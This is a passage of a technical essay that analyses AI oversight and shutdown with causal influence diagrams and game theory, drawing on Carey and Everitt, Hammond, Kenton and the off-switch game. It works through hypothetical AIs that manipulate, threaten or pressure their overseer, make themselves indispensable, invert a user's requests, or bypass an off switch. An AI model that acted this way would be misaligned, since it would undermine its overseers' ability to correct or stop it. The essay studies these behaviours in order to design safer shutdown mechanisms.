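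Carey expects a second player to complicate the path test. If the modeller assumes a Nash equilibrium, the other player can no longer follow just any rule, so a test designed for games should be able to exclude some incentives that the single-agent test leaves open. For example, there is a path from the message sent every night to the AI's utility, but an overseer who expects the message ignores it.

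The path test can also miss an incentive, because a player who knows the AI's policy can respond to it by a route that the diagram does not contain. Threats can work this way. Suppose the AI's policy is to delete files worth 30 to the overseer if she halts the job. The deletion comes after her command, so no arrow can lead from it to the command, and the path test shows no incentive. But if she knows the policy, she will halt the job only when the other work is worth more than 80, and the job will run 80% of the time.

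If deleting the files would leave the AI at all worse off, it has no reason to carry out the threat once the human has halted the job. The threat therefore can't be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it should affect her decision only if she believes that the AI's policy is already fixed.

### Information, payoffs and pressure

A message influences the overseer by changing what she believes about the job, while a threat changes what she stands to lose by halting it. The AI could also change her payoffs without a threat, by making itself indispensable. For example, it could store its results in a format that no other program can read, so that she loses 30 if she halts it. Her best rule is then the same as under the threat.

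Pressure affects her choice without giving her a reason. Suppose the AI fills her screen with requests to continue until she clicks "yes" to get rid of them, and experiments show that this raises the chance of approval to 80%. She has learned nothing about the job, and halting it would be no worse for her than before.

The table compares the predictions of two models. One uses a rule estimated from past behaviour, including past responses to cheerful messages and repeated requests. In the other, the overseer is perfectly rational, knows the AI's policy, has the goals described above and draws no conclusion from silence. Each action lowers the AI's utility by 1, so the AI benefits on average if the chance of running rises to 80% (an expected utility of 7 instead of 5) but not if it stays at 50% (4 instead of 5).

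| What the AI does | Kind of influence | Chance of running, rule estimated in advance | Chance of running, strategic overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a cheerful message every night | Information | 80% | 50% |
| Makes halting the job cost her 30 | Changed payoffs | 50% | 80% |
| Repeats its request until she gives in | Pressure | 80% | 50% |

The estimated rule mispredicts how the overseer responds to information because the meaning of a message depends on when the AI sends it, and the new AI sends it at different times from the old ones. The rule can also underestimate how often the overseer lets the job run. If a new AI sent the message only when the job was going well, an overseer who knew this would always let the job run after a message, but the rule would still predict an 80% chance of that.

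When the AI changes the human's payoffs, the estimated rule mispredicts her commands because it has no input for the cost of halting. A modeller who foresees that the AI might make itself indispensable can add that input, but past data may contain no case from which to estimate its effect. The strategic model doesn't need such data, but it must include the action that makes halting costly and correctly represent what the human values.

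A model that treats the human as perfectly rational cannot represent pressure, because her best response depends only on her beliefs and payoffs. The modeller could subtract 30 from her utility for halting while the requests keep coming, which would produce the right commands. But in that model, giving in would benefit her on any evening when the other work is worth between 50 and 80, so the harm that the modeller wanted to study would not appear.

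Carey and Everitt's conditions for safe shutdown address some of these influences better than others. They require an AI to obey shutdown requests, to ensure that the human is vigilant, and to be cautious. An AI is cautious if the human's expected utility after shutting it down would be no lower than a neutral level of zero. Carey and Everitt added this last condition because an obedient AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would have no need to stop it.

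Whether an AI counts as cautious depends on what zero means. In the example, the other work is worth 50 on average, and halting the indispensable AI loses 30 of that, leaving the overseer with 20. The AI is cautious if zero means having no use of the computer at all, but not if it means what she would have had if the AI had never been installed.

According to Carey and Everitt, an AI that meets the conditions cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. It can still influence the human's mood, preferences and her instructions about other matters, if it does enough good to make up for any harm. Their example is an AI that cures cancer and manipulates someone into giving it more computing power.

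### A chatbot that swaps its user's requests

Carey and Everitt use the term *shutdown problem* for any diagram that, like their chatbot example, has a chain from the AI's early conduct to the human's request, the AI's response, shutdown and then utility. The AI counts as shut down only if any other systems it has created have stopped too. Because the diagram separates the response from the shutdown, it can represent an AI that tries to stop but can't because its earlier conduct set other systems running, as well as a human who can shut the AI down regardless of its response.

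The chatbot example is small enough to calculate by hand. Each variable is 0 or 1:

- $L$ is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if she would be better off without it. The two are equally likely.
- $M$ is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her.
- $H$ is her request, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "shut down".
- $O$ is the chatbot's response, and $S$ is 1 if it keeps running.

The equations are

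$$H=M\oplus L,\qquad S=O,\qquad U=S(2L-1)$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Without manipulation, the user asks for what is good for her. With manipulation, she asks for the opposite. Her utility $U$ is 1 if a conversation she values continues, −1 if one she would be better off without continues, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

The *respect-obey* policy leaves the human alone and does what she asks. If she values the conversation, it continues and she gets 1. Otherwise, it stops and she gets 0. Her expected utility is 1/2. The *manipulate-invert* policy makes her ask for the opposite of what is good for her and then does the opposite of what she asks, so the two reversals cancel out.

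| Chatbot's policy | Her utility if she values the conversation | Her utility if she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, obey | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Respect, invert | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, invert | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Respect-obey and manipulate-invert lead to the same outcome for every user, so her utility cannot distinguish them. Carey and Everitt separate them with a condition on obedience:

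$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ means that someone sets the request to "shut down", whatever the user would have asked for. The respect-obey chatbot then stops, while the manipulate-invert chatbot keeps running. This difference would matter to a user who changed her mind.

The equation for $H$ describes an overseer who follows a fixed rule and is being manipulated. The manipulation reverses her request without giving her any information or changing her payoffs. If she is instead a player who knows that the chatbot does the opposite of what she asks, she should ask it to continue when she wants it to stop, and to shut down when she wants it to keep running. Her best response is therefore $H=1-L$, which is also how the manipulated overseer behaves.

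The same reversed requests can therefore come from a user whose judgement the chatbot has subverted or from one who has worked out that it does the opposite of what she asks. A record of her requests would not show which. If the chatbot started obeying again while still attempting to manipulate her, the strategic user would go back to asking for what she wanted and would still get 1/2. The manipulated user would keep asking for the opposite, and her expected utility would fall to −1/2.

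The user has to know about the inversion. A rational user who wrongly believed the chatbot was obedient would ask for what she wanted and get −1/2.

Because its training rewards long conversations, the chatbot may not be trying to help her at all. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. A path leads from $M$ through $H$ to this reward, so the chatbot could have an instrumental control incentive on her request. Whether it does depends on the rest of the model.

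If the chatbot is free to ignore the user, it can keep running whatever she asks, so it gains nothing by changing her request. If it has to obey and does not know whether she values the conversation, it still gains nothing, because manipulation would switch half of all users from "shut down" to "continue" and the other half the opposite way, leaving the chance of running at 50%. But if it has to obey and can tell what users want, it can choose to manipulate only those who would otherwise ask it to stop. This raises the chance of running to 100%, so it has a strong incentive to influence their requests. Making an AI obedient can therefore give it a reason to manipulate its overseer that it did not have when it could ignore her.

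### Designing an AI to ignore its own influence

Instead of forbidding manipulation, a designer can try to remove the reward for it. In *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Nate Soares and colleagues developed further, the AI receives compensation when the human asks it to stop. Let $R_N$ be its normal reward and $R_S$ a reward for shutting down properly. The compensation is

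$$f=\mathbb{E}[R_N\mid \text{continue}]-\mathbb{E}[R_S\mid \text{shut down}]$$

If $q$ is the probability that she asks it to continue, its expected total is

$$q\,\mathbb{E}[R_N\mid \text{continue}]+(1-q)\big(\mathbb{E}[R_S\mid \text{shut down}]+f\big)=\mathbb{E}[R_N\mid \text{continue}]$$

The probability $q$ drops out, so the AI gains nothing by raising or lowering it. (The last line of Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm adds the compensation to $R_N$ instead of $R_S$, which would leave $q$ in the result.) In the overnight job, the AI now compares 10 without the message to 9 with it, so it stays silent even if the overseer is easy to persuade.

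The AI plans its early actions as though it could never be asked to shut down, so it does not prepare for such a request. Suppose it can start a helper program that nobody can stop and that raises its normal reward from 10 to 12. The designer sets $R_S$ to $-k$ if anything is still running after a request to shut down. The compensation then rises to $12+k$, which cancels the penalty. The AI starts the helper because it gets 12 with it and 10 without it.

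*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, corrects this. The AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R_N\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{continue})]+\mathbb{E}[R_S\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{shut down})]$$

The AI plans for both requests, giving them weights that its actions cannot change. Starting the helper now scores $12-k$ and not starting it scores 10, so a penalty $k$ above 2 deters the AI from starting it. Sending the message still scores 9, compared with 10 for staying silent.

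Both designs remove the instrumental control incentive on the request, but the AI may still influence it as a side effect. Suppose the cheerful message adds 1 to the AI's reward, perhaps because its normal reward counts the messages people read. Both kinds of indifferent AI then send it, since their total reward is 11 instead of 10. If the overseer follows the fixed rule, she lets the job run 80% of the time, just as if the AI had set out to persuade her. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case, in which the normal reward includes a small bonus for manipulation. Under either design, the AI manipulates the user and then obeys every request, but the user sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown she needs.

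Indifference also gives the AI no reason to keep her informed. Suppose that warning her about a failing job reduces the AI's utility by 1 and lowers the chance that she lets the job run from 50% to 20%. An ordinary AI would get 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 for warning her and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for staying silent. An indifferent AI would get 10 − 1 = 9 for warning her and 10 for staying silent. Indifference cuts the loss from warning her from 4 to 1, but the AI still does better by saying nothing.

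This is why Carey and Everitt can prove that these designs lead to safe shutdown only by also assuming that an AI optimising such an objective will leave the human vigilant. Carey and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive on one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as its proxy. An AI with no incentive to influence the overseer's command might still receive more reward when she is in a good mood. If she rarely halts jobs in that mood, the AI will influence her commands by improving her mood.

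Whether a diagram shows an incentive can also depend on how the modeller draws the AI. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is drawn as maximising reward, the future state of the world lies on a path from its action to its utility, but if it is drawn as maximising the learned estimate, the future state is only a side effect. The program is the same in both diagrams, and any harmful influence it has on the future may be just as finely tuned to its goal.

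Designers who worry about side effects could use an impact measure, which here would penalise the AI whenever the overseer's commands move away from some baseline, such as halting half of all jobs. Carey points out that this penalty would make the AI's utility depend on her commands and so create an instrumental control incentive on them. If a power shortage gave the overseer good reason to halt more jobs, the AI would gain by hiding the shortage from her.

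An indifferent AI can look, on paper, like an ordinary AI with a noise overseer, because in both cases the AI calculates as if its messages had no effect on the command. Carey and Everitt distinguish the two by drawing the indifferent AI's situation twice, in two rows of a diagram. One row shows what actually happens, including the arrow from the AI's early conduct to the human's request. The other shows an imagined case in which the request is set from outside. The AI's reward depends only on the imagined case, so no path leads from the actual request to the reward, and the path test correctly shows no incentive.

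Modelling an ordinary AI's overseer as noise removes the arrow from the AI's conduct to the actual request. The path test again finds no incentive, but this time the diagram is wrong if the overseer responds to messages. The AI's reward still depends on what she actually commands, so if she follows the fixed rule, the AI will send the message to get 7 instead of 5.

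## Why is it circular to treat a responsive overseer as given?

Sending a cheerful message every night is worth 7 to the AI only if the overseer keeps trusting such messages after they become routine. The reasoning is circular because the calculation takes her trust as given, but the resulting policy gives her reason to stop trusting the messages.

1. The overseer learned her rule from earlier AI systems, whose rare cheerful messages mostly came on good nights. She therefore lets the job run 80% of the time after a message and 50% of the time without one.
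2. A modeller copies these two percentages into a chance node.
3. Against these percentages, the AI's best policy is to send a message every night.
4. Once the overseer knows that policy, she stops finding the messages encouraging and lets the job run half the time. The AI would have done better to stay silent.

Let $R(\pi)$ be the rule that the overseer adopts once she knows the AI's policy $\pi$, and let $B(r)$ be the AI's best policy against a rule $r$. If $\pi_0$ is the policy of the earlier systems, then

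$$r_0=R(\pi_0),\qquad \pi_1=B(r_0),\qquad r_1=R(\pi_1)\neq r_0$$

The modeller has correctly found the best policy against $r_0$, but $r_0$ is no longer the overseer's rule when the AI follows that policy.

Repeating the calculation with the new rule may not help. If the overseer lets the job run half the time whether or not the AI sends a message, the AI's best policy is silence. Suppose that after some months without messages, she would again treat a message as good news, at 80%. The AI's best policy is then to send one every night, and the modeller is back at step 3.

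The circularity arises because the 80% depends partly on how often the AI would have sent the same message if the job had been failing. That frequency is part of the AI's policy, and the overseer can't observe it from one evening's message. Her reaction to the message isn't circular by itself, since a chance node can contain it.

A model can take a human's beliefs as given in the same way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a human comes equipped with a belief function. For each observation $o$, the function gives a probability to every course of events $\xi$ that might lie behind it. The paper mentions that these could be probabilities updated on the observation, starting from some distribution over courses of events. If that distribution describes what the AI really does under policy $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

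$$b_\pi(\xi\mid o)=\frac{P^{\pi}(\xi)}{\sum_{\xi'\,:\,O(\xi')=o}P^{\pi}(\xi')}\qquad\text{if } O(\xi)=o$$

and zero otherwise, where $O(\xi)$ is what the human sees when $\xi$ happens. The policy appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a belief function that is accurate for one AI may be wrong for the next.

A modeller can avoid the circle by giving the human a rule that ignores the AI's policy. Tong analyses a "myopic" operator, who decides whether to step in from her initial beliefs alone, and then finds the robot's best policy with her rule held fixed. In the simplified warehouse game, a myopic operator would halt requests only if the initial chance of a broken bracket were above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%. At 30% she approves everything, so the robot has no reason to ask, and her expected utility is 49. This calculation is consistent only because she never considers why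 the robot is making a request. If she did, she could reach the equilibrium worth 301.

### Mechanism variables

An ordinary influence diagram cannot show that one person's rule depends on another's policy. Hammond and colleagues therefore give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, with an arrow from the mechanism variable to the ordinary one. The mechanism variable represents the rule or probabilities that determine the ordinary variable's value. In the overnight job, the mechanism variable for the state of the job is the 50% chance of a good night, the one for the message is the AI's decision rule, and the one for the command is the overseer's rule. The enlarged diagram is a *mechanised graph*.

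Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules depend on which. The AI decides when to send messages based on how the overseer responds, so an arrow runs from her rule to the AI's. If she also responds to the AI's policy, another arrow runs back, forming a loop that an ordinary influence diagram cannot contain. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes that loops between mechanisms are allowed, although the ordinary part of the graph must still have none.

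In a mechanised graph, arrows from other mechanism variables may enter a player's decision rule but not the parameters of a chance node, which the modeller sets. Drawing the overseer as a chance node therefore rules out by definition any effect of the AI's policy on her rule. An analyst who finds no such effect in the diagram has only restated the assumption made in drawing it.

Modelling the overseer as a decision node allows an arrow from the AI's rule to hers but does not require one. If a warehouse operator could inspect the bracket herself, her rule would not have to depend on the robot's, as long as she chose sensibly even in response to requests the robot never makes.

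Unlike the ordinary diagram, a mechanised graph also contains the path through which a threat works. If the AI threatens to delete the overseer's files, the path runs from the AI's decision rule for deleting them to her decision rule, then to her command and the AI's utility. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a minimal version of this structure, in which one agent's action affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. The first agent's decision rule can still affect its own utility, because the second agent may respond to that rule. Their method assumes that agents do not exploit this path, and they leave open which agents would learn to.

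### Interventions before and after policies are chosen

The same change to a game can have different effects depending on whether the players know about it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made after.

- If the intervention comes before, the agents know about it and can adapt. It changes a mechanism variable, and its effects can spread to other agents' rules.
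- If it comes after, the agents keep the policies they have, even if those are no longer sensible. It changes an ordinary variable and leaves every rule alone.

The words "before" and "after" refer to what the agents know when they choose their policies, not to the order of moves in the game.

Hammond and colleagues use a job market as their example. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. A firm's automated hiring system can detect whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

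In one equilibrium, lazy workers skip university and hard workers go half the time, while the firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others. Suppose a lottery instead sends half of all workers to university, regardless of type. If the firm does not know about the lottery, its hiring rule stays the same, and the worker's expected utility is 0.5 × (5 − 1.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.75. If the firm knows before it chooses a rule, a degree no longer carries information about the worker. The firm's best rule is then to hire everyone, which gives the worker an expected utility of 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

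Likewise, if someone makes the AI send a message every night without the overseer's knowledge, she lets the overnight job run 80% of the time, compared with 50% if she knows. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the agents play the game repeatedly. Changing a mechanism then means changing every round, so the agents have time to adapt, while changing an ordinary variable means changing a single round after their behaviour has settled. An extra message on one bad night will therefore probably persuade the overseer to let the job run, but she will not be persuaded if the extra messages continue for a year.

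The 80% figure correctly predicts the effect of a change that the overseer doesn't know about. The modeller's mistake is to use it to predict the effect of a new policy that the overseer will learn about.

Even a careful experiment may not solve the problem, because people may also respond to the experiment, so the decision rule it measures may be partly a product of the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines trials in which people make decisions with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The usual causal model leaves out the decision-maker and treats each case separately. The paper's model adds hidden variables for the decision-maker's internal state, which can link her decisions in different cases, and includes a direct influence of the trial's design on the biases involved.

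### A recommender with no apparent reason to influence its user

The path test for instrumental control incentives assumes that the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes do not depend on anything else. Kenton and colleagues use an example from Everitt and colleagues to show how a hidden dependence can undermine the test's conclusions.

In the example, an AI system recommends posts to a user. Its designers want posts that suit her interests, but they worry that a system rewarded for clicks will show her polarising posts to make her clicks easier to predict. The diagram has a path from the posts through her later opinions to her clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence those opinions.

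Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts can still change her opinions, but no path now leads from her changed opinions to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them under the path test. Everitt and colleagues conclude that changing her opinions would be irrelevant to the system's performance.

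The design's safety depends on where the predictions come from. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a model to data on past users, whose opinions may have changed in response to the posts they saw.

Suppose a new user clicks on 30% of calm posts and 20% of angry ones. After weeks of seeing angry posts, her opinions harden and she clicks on 50% of the angry ones. If the data come mostly from users whose opinions have hardened this way, the fitted model predicts a click rate of 50% for angry posts and 30% for calm ones, so the system shows angry posts. If angry posts did not affect people's opinions, their click rate in the data would be 20%, and the system would show calm posts. The system's policy therefore depends on how posts change people, even though its reward does not depend on this user's later opinions.

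In the mechanised graph, this dependence is a path that starts with an arrow from the mechanism for the user's later opinions to the mechanism for the reward, because how she reacts affects what the fitted model predicts. A second arrow runs from the reward mechanism to the system's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret the path as goal-directed influence on the user, since the system adapts its behaviour to how its recommendations influence her.

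Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They warned that the predictions must be about the original user and exclude the effect of earlier posts on her opinions. They suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. In the example, such a model would predict 20% for angry posts and 30% for calm ones, and the system would show calm posts. But the ordinary diagram is the same for both ways of training the model, so it cannot show whether a designer has followed the advice.

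In a narrow sense, the original claim is true for both models. Once the predictions are fixed, changing this particular user's opinions cannot raise the reward, so the system has no formal incentive to change them. This does not guarantee that the system is safe, because it may still choose the posts that change people in whatever way yields the most reward.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust graphical incentive analysis only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of the non-decision nodes. This condition is close to a common assumption in causality research, that changing one mechanism does not change the others. The assumption is reasonable for the effect of altitude on air temperature, which follows the same physical law in a flat country as in a mountainous one. It fails for an agent's decision rule, which may change when other mechanisms do.

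An overseer can violate the condition in two ways. If developers fit a reward model to her past approvals, an arrow runs from her rule to the mechanism for the AI's reward, as in the recommender example. If she adapts to the AI's policy, an arrow runs from the AI's rule to hers, which a chance node cannot represent. In either case, the ordinary diagram may look complete, and the path test may still give a misleading answer.

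*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes how to train an agent on a reward that excludes any effect its actions have through a chosen variable. The paper tests this on a simulated news recommender, treating users' preferences as off limits but allowing the system to earn their loyalty through good service. To calculate the reward, it replaces users' actual preferences with assumed ones, in which each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at each step. This training reduced the change in users' preferences without affecting the change in loyalty. However, the paper warns that removing the incentive to influence a variable is not enough to ensure safety.

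### How a chance-node model can allow for a responsive human

Carey and Everitt keep the human as a chance node but judge her rule against the AI's actual policy, through their vigilance condition. If $pa_H$ is what she observes, $H=0$ is a request to shut down, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility she would get if the AI shut down, she is vigilant when

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U\mid pa_H]<\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}\mid pa_H]\;\Longrightarrow\;H=0$$

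The expectations depend on $\pi$, which covers what the AI has already done and what it would do later. Suppose a warehouse operator approves every request. If the robot asks before every grasp, approval is worth 49 on average and halting is worth 0, so she is vigilant. If it asks only about broken brackets, approval is worth −840, so she is not vigilant.

Vigilance is a weaker requirement than a best response. Someone who halts every request is always vigilant, no matter how much good work she prevents. To maximise $U$, she would also have to let the AI continue whenever that was better for her.

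In a game, the human adjusts her rule to the AI's policy, whereas Carey and Everitt leave the adjusting to the AI. They propose an algorithm that maximises the AI's reward subject to three constraints: the AI is obedient, the AI is cautious, and the human is certain to be vigilant. The algorithm requires as input the probability that the human is vigilant under each policy the AI might adopt. If she would change her rule on learning about a new policy, someone has to predict that change and include it in the input. If she were modelled as a player, the change would be derived from her goals and information.

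*Non-obstruction* is a test of whether the human is really in control. Alex Turner, who proposed the idea, asked what would happen if she changed her mind. In the formal version, the analyst lists some possible changes in her values, $g^U_1,\dots,g^U_n$, and pairs each with a change in her behaviour, $g^H_1,\dots,g^H_n$. For example, a user who comes to like a chatbot might stop asking it to shut down. The AI's policy is non-obstructive with respect to these pairs if, for every $i$,

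$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\quad\text{after replacing her utility with } g^U_i \text{ and her rule with } g^H_i$$

In words, the human must do at least as well with the AI as she would if it shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every pair of changes that preserves vigilance. A pair preserves vigilance if the human stays vigilant in every situation where she was vigilant before.

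The definition allows for a human whose behaviour changes with her values, but the analyst has to specify the change in behaviour as well as the change in values. In a player model, the analyst would change only the human's utility and then work out her new best response to the AI's policy.

The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the earlier example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. Suppose she comes to dislike every conversation with it, so that continuing is worth −1 to her and shutdown is worth 0. If an analyst assumes that she now always asks it to shut down, the chatbot keeps running, she gets −1, and the policy is obstructive. But if she is modelled as a player who knows about the inversion, she asks the chatbot to continue. It then shuts down and she gets 0, so it passes the test, judged by her preferences.

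The verdict based on the hand-specified change seems better here, because a user is hardly in control if she can't stop a chatbot until she discovers that it inverts her requests. But an analyst who chooses only a few pairs may leave out the change in behaviour that matters most. The theorem avoids this by covering every pair that preserves vigilance, including pairs that no real person would exhibit.

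### Is the circle harmless at a fixed point?

A modeller could reply that the overseer's rule need not be out of date. The modeller could look for a policy and a rule that fit each other:

$$\pi^*\in B(r^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r^*=R(\pi^*)$$

Such a pair is a fixed point, because going around the circle leads back to the same pair. (The symbol ∈ allows for several equally good policies.) If the overseer's reaction is always a best response, the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium.

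This reply answers the original objection. If the AI adopts $\pi^*$, the overseer has no reason to abandon $r^*$, so the model correctly predicts her commands and the AI's expected utility. The modeller can put $r^*$ into a chance node and, by the result on relabelling, get the same best responses for the AI. The model also correctly predicts what happens if the AI departs from $\pi^*$ on one night without the overseer knowing.

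The overseer's behaviour at a fixed point may not correctly predict what she would do if the AI adopted a different policy and she found out. In the earlier example, the overseer's other work is always worth 60. If the AI never sends a message and she halts the job every night, whether or not she gets a message, the two are at a fixed point that gives the AI 0. Sending a message would lower the AI's payoff by 1, and she would still halt the job. But if the AI committed to sending messages on all good nights and 60% of bad ones, and she knew this, she would let the job run after a message and the AI would get 7.2.

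The fixed point misses this policy because it tests every alternative against the same rule. If $u(\pi,r)$ is the AI's expected utility, the two problems are

$$\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,r^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,R(\pi))$$

The second problem is the relevant one if a training process tries out many policies and gives overseers time to adjust to each. An AI trained this way could learn to exploit the overseer's reaction to its policy, the possibility that Kenton and colleagues set aside.

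A model may also have several fixed points, or none. Hammond and colleagues find three types of equilibrium in the job market.

| What the worker does | Whom the system hires | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes to university | Everyone without a degree, and graduates at any rate | 5 |
| Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
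| Always goes to university | All graduates and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

In each equilibrium, the worker and the firm respond correctly to each other, so a modeller cannot tell from consistency alone which rule to put into a chance node. Hammond and colleagues suggest reporting the answers from all the equilibria, checking whether a claim holds in every one, or assigning probabilities to the equilibria.

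An equilibrium may also leave part of a rule undetermined. If no worker goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate, so hiring all graduates and hiring none are equally good rules. If someone then forces a worker to go without telling the firm, the worker's expected utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on how the firm's rule treats graduates. Similarly, an equilibrium may not determine how an overseer would respond to a message that the AI never sends.

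Fixed points can also move when someone changes the rules, so behaviour in the old equilibrium may not predict behaviour in the new one. Hammond and colleagues model two British home insurers, using market data from 2013 to 2018. In equilibrium, both charge new customers £206 and existing customers £244. The regulator proposed banning this price difference and expected customers to be better off on average. In the model, one insurer responds to the ban by charging everyone £288 and the other by charging everyone £250, and the average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also eliminates the £38 cost of switching insurers, both charge £224 and the gain rises to £72.

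The designer of an oversight system faces the same difficulty. In the original overnight job, where the value of the other work varies, there is a fixed point at which the AI stays silent and the overseer lets the job run half the time, whether or not a message comes. Her expected utility is 62.5. Suppose the designer makes it impossible for the AI to send a cheerful message unless the job is going well. If the model keeps her old rule in a chance node, the change appears worthless, because the AI still gains nothing by sending messages. But an overseer who knows about the change will always let the job run after a message. The AI will then send one whenever the job is going well, so she can safely halt the job when none comes, and her expected utility rises to 75.

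## How do the two models differ in shutdown games?

When the human's best rule depends on the AI's policy, several rules may each be best for some policy. In a shutdown game with only four possible situations, two such rules lead to opposite predictions about which requests the AI makes and when it bypasses the human.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original off-switch game so that the human and the AI can each know something the other does not. They still share a payoff, and asking the human does not itself lower that payoff. In the original game, asking a rational human is never worse than acting alone. When both have private information, they may do best if the AI sometimes acts without asking the human.

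### The File Deletion Game

A user wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

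| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one. The assistant can run the code, discard it for a payoff of 0, or ask the user. If it asks, the user either lets the code run or switches the assistant off, which also gives 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks, so the user learns nothing about the code from a request. On version 1.0, approval is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

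The user and the assistant do better if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, which means it bypasses the off switch half the time. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

### Two rules that confirm themselves

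If the user is modelled as a chance node with the same rule, approving only on version 2.0, the assistant's best reply is the policy just described. With legacy code, running it is worth 1 on average and asking is worth −0.5, so the assistant runs it. With modern code, running it is worth 0 and asking is worth 2.5, so the assistant asks. The expected payoff is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75.

If she instead approves only on version 1.0, asking about legacy code is worth 1.5, which is better than running it. Asking about modern code is worth −2.5, so the assistant should either drop it or run it, both of which are worth 0 on average. The expected payoff is (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75.

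This second rule is right if the assistant asks only about legacy code, which gives +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, even though version 2.0 is safer on average. Each rule is therefore the user's best response to the policy it induces, and both pairs are Nash equilibria.

| What the assistant does | User approves only on 2.0 | User approves only on 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.75 | −0.75 |
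| Asks about legacy code, drops modern code | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always asks | 1 | −0.5 |
| Runs legacy code, drops modern code | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A modeller can fix either rule, find the assistant's best reply and then check whether the user would want to change her rule. The user would not, so this check won't show the modeller that the pair is stuck at 0.75, which is less than they would get if the assistant always asked. Both would have to change at once to escape. If only the assistant switches to the better policy, the payoff falls to −0.75, and if only the user switches, it falls to −0.25.

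The assistant's behaviour around shutdown also differs between the two equilibria. In the better one, it runs legacy code without permission, while in the worse one it can drop all modern code and so never run anything without permission. A modeller who started from the wrong rule could conclude that the assistant had no reason to avoid the off switch.

The values 1 and 1.75 are in the paper, but the equilibrium worth 0.75 is not. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest payoff and leave other solution concepts to future work. This is reasonable if the user and the assistant can agree on their policies beforehand. Without that agreement, treating the user as a player does not determine which rule she follows.

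The user's history might determine which equilibrium she and the assistant reach. A user who decides from the average payoffs, without thinking about why the assistant is asking, approves only on version 2.0, and the assistant's response to that policy leads to the better equilibrium. A user accustomed to an earlier assistant that asked only about legacy code would approve only on version 1.0.

There are also equilibria worth 0.5, in which the assistant never asks and the user would approve any request. Her policy can be reasonable, because if she thought an unexpected request had a 75% chance of being about legacy code, approval would be worth 1 on version 1.0 and 0.5 on version 2.0.

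Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if an AI avoids shutdown, even when doing so maximises the human's payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. A designer may then want to accept a payoff below 1.75 to keep her in charge.

### What better information and communication do

Garber and colleagues prove several results about jointly best policies. They also study a fixed-rule overseer who, like the myopic warehouse operator, infers nothing from the fact that the AI is asking. Her rule changes only if her own information does. The table shows which results still hold for this overseer.

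| Result for jointly best policies | Does it hold with this fixed-rule human? |
|---|---|
| If the AI's information adds nothing to the human's, the AI can always ask | Yes |
| If the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, the AI never needs to ask | Yes |
| Better information for the AI never lowers the payoff | Yes |
| Better information for the human never lowers the payoff | No |
| If the AI can report everything it observes, it can always ask | No |
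| If the human can report everything she observes, the AI never needs to ask | Yes, if the AI knows how she reports it |

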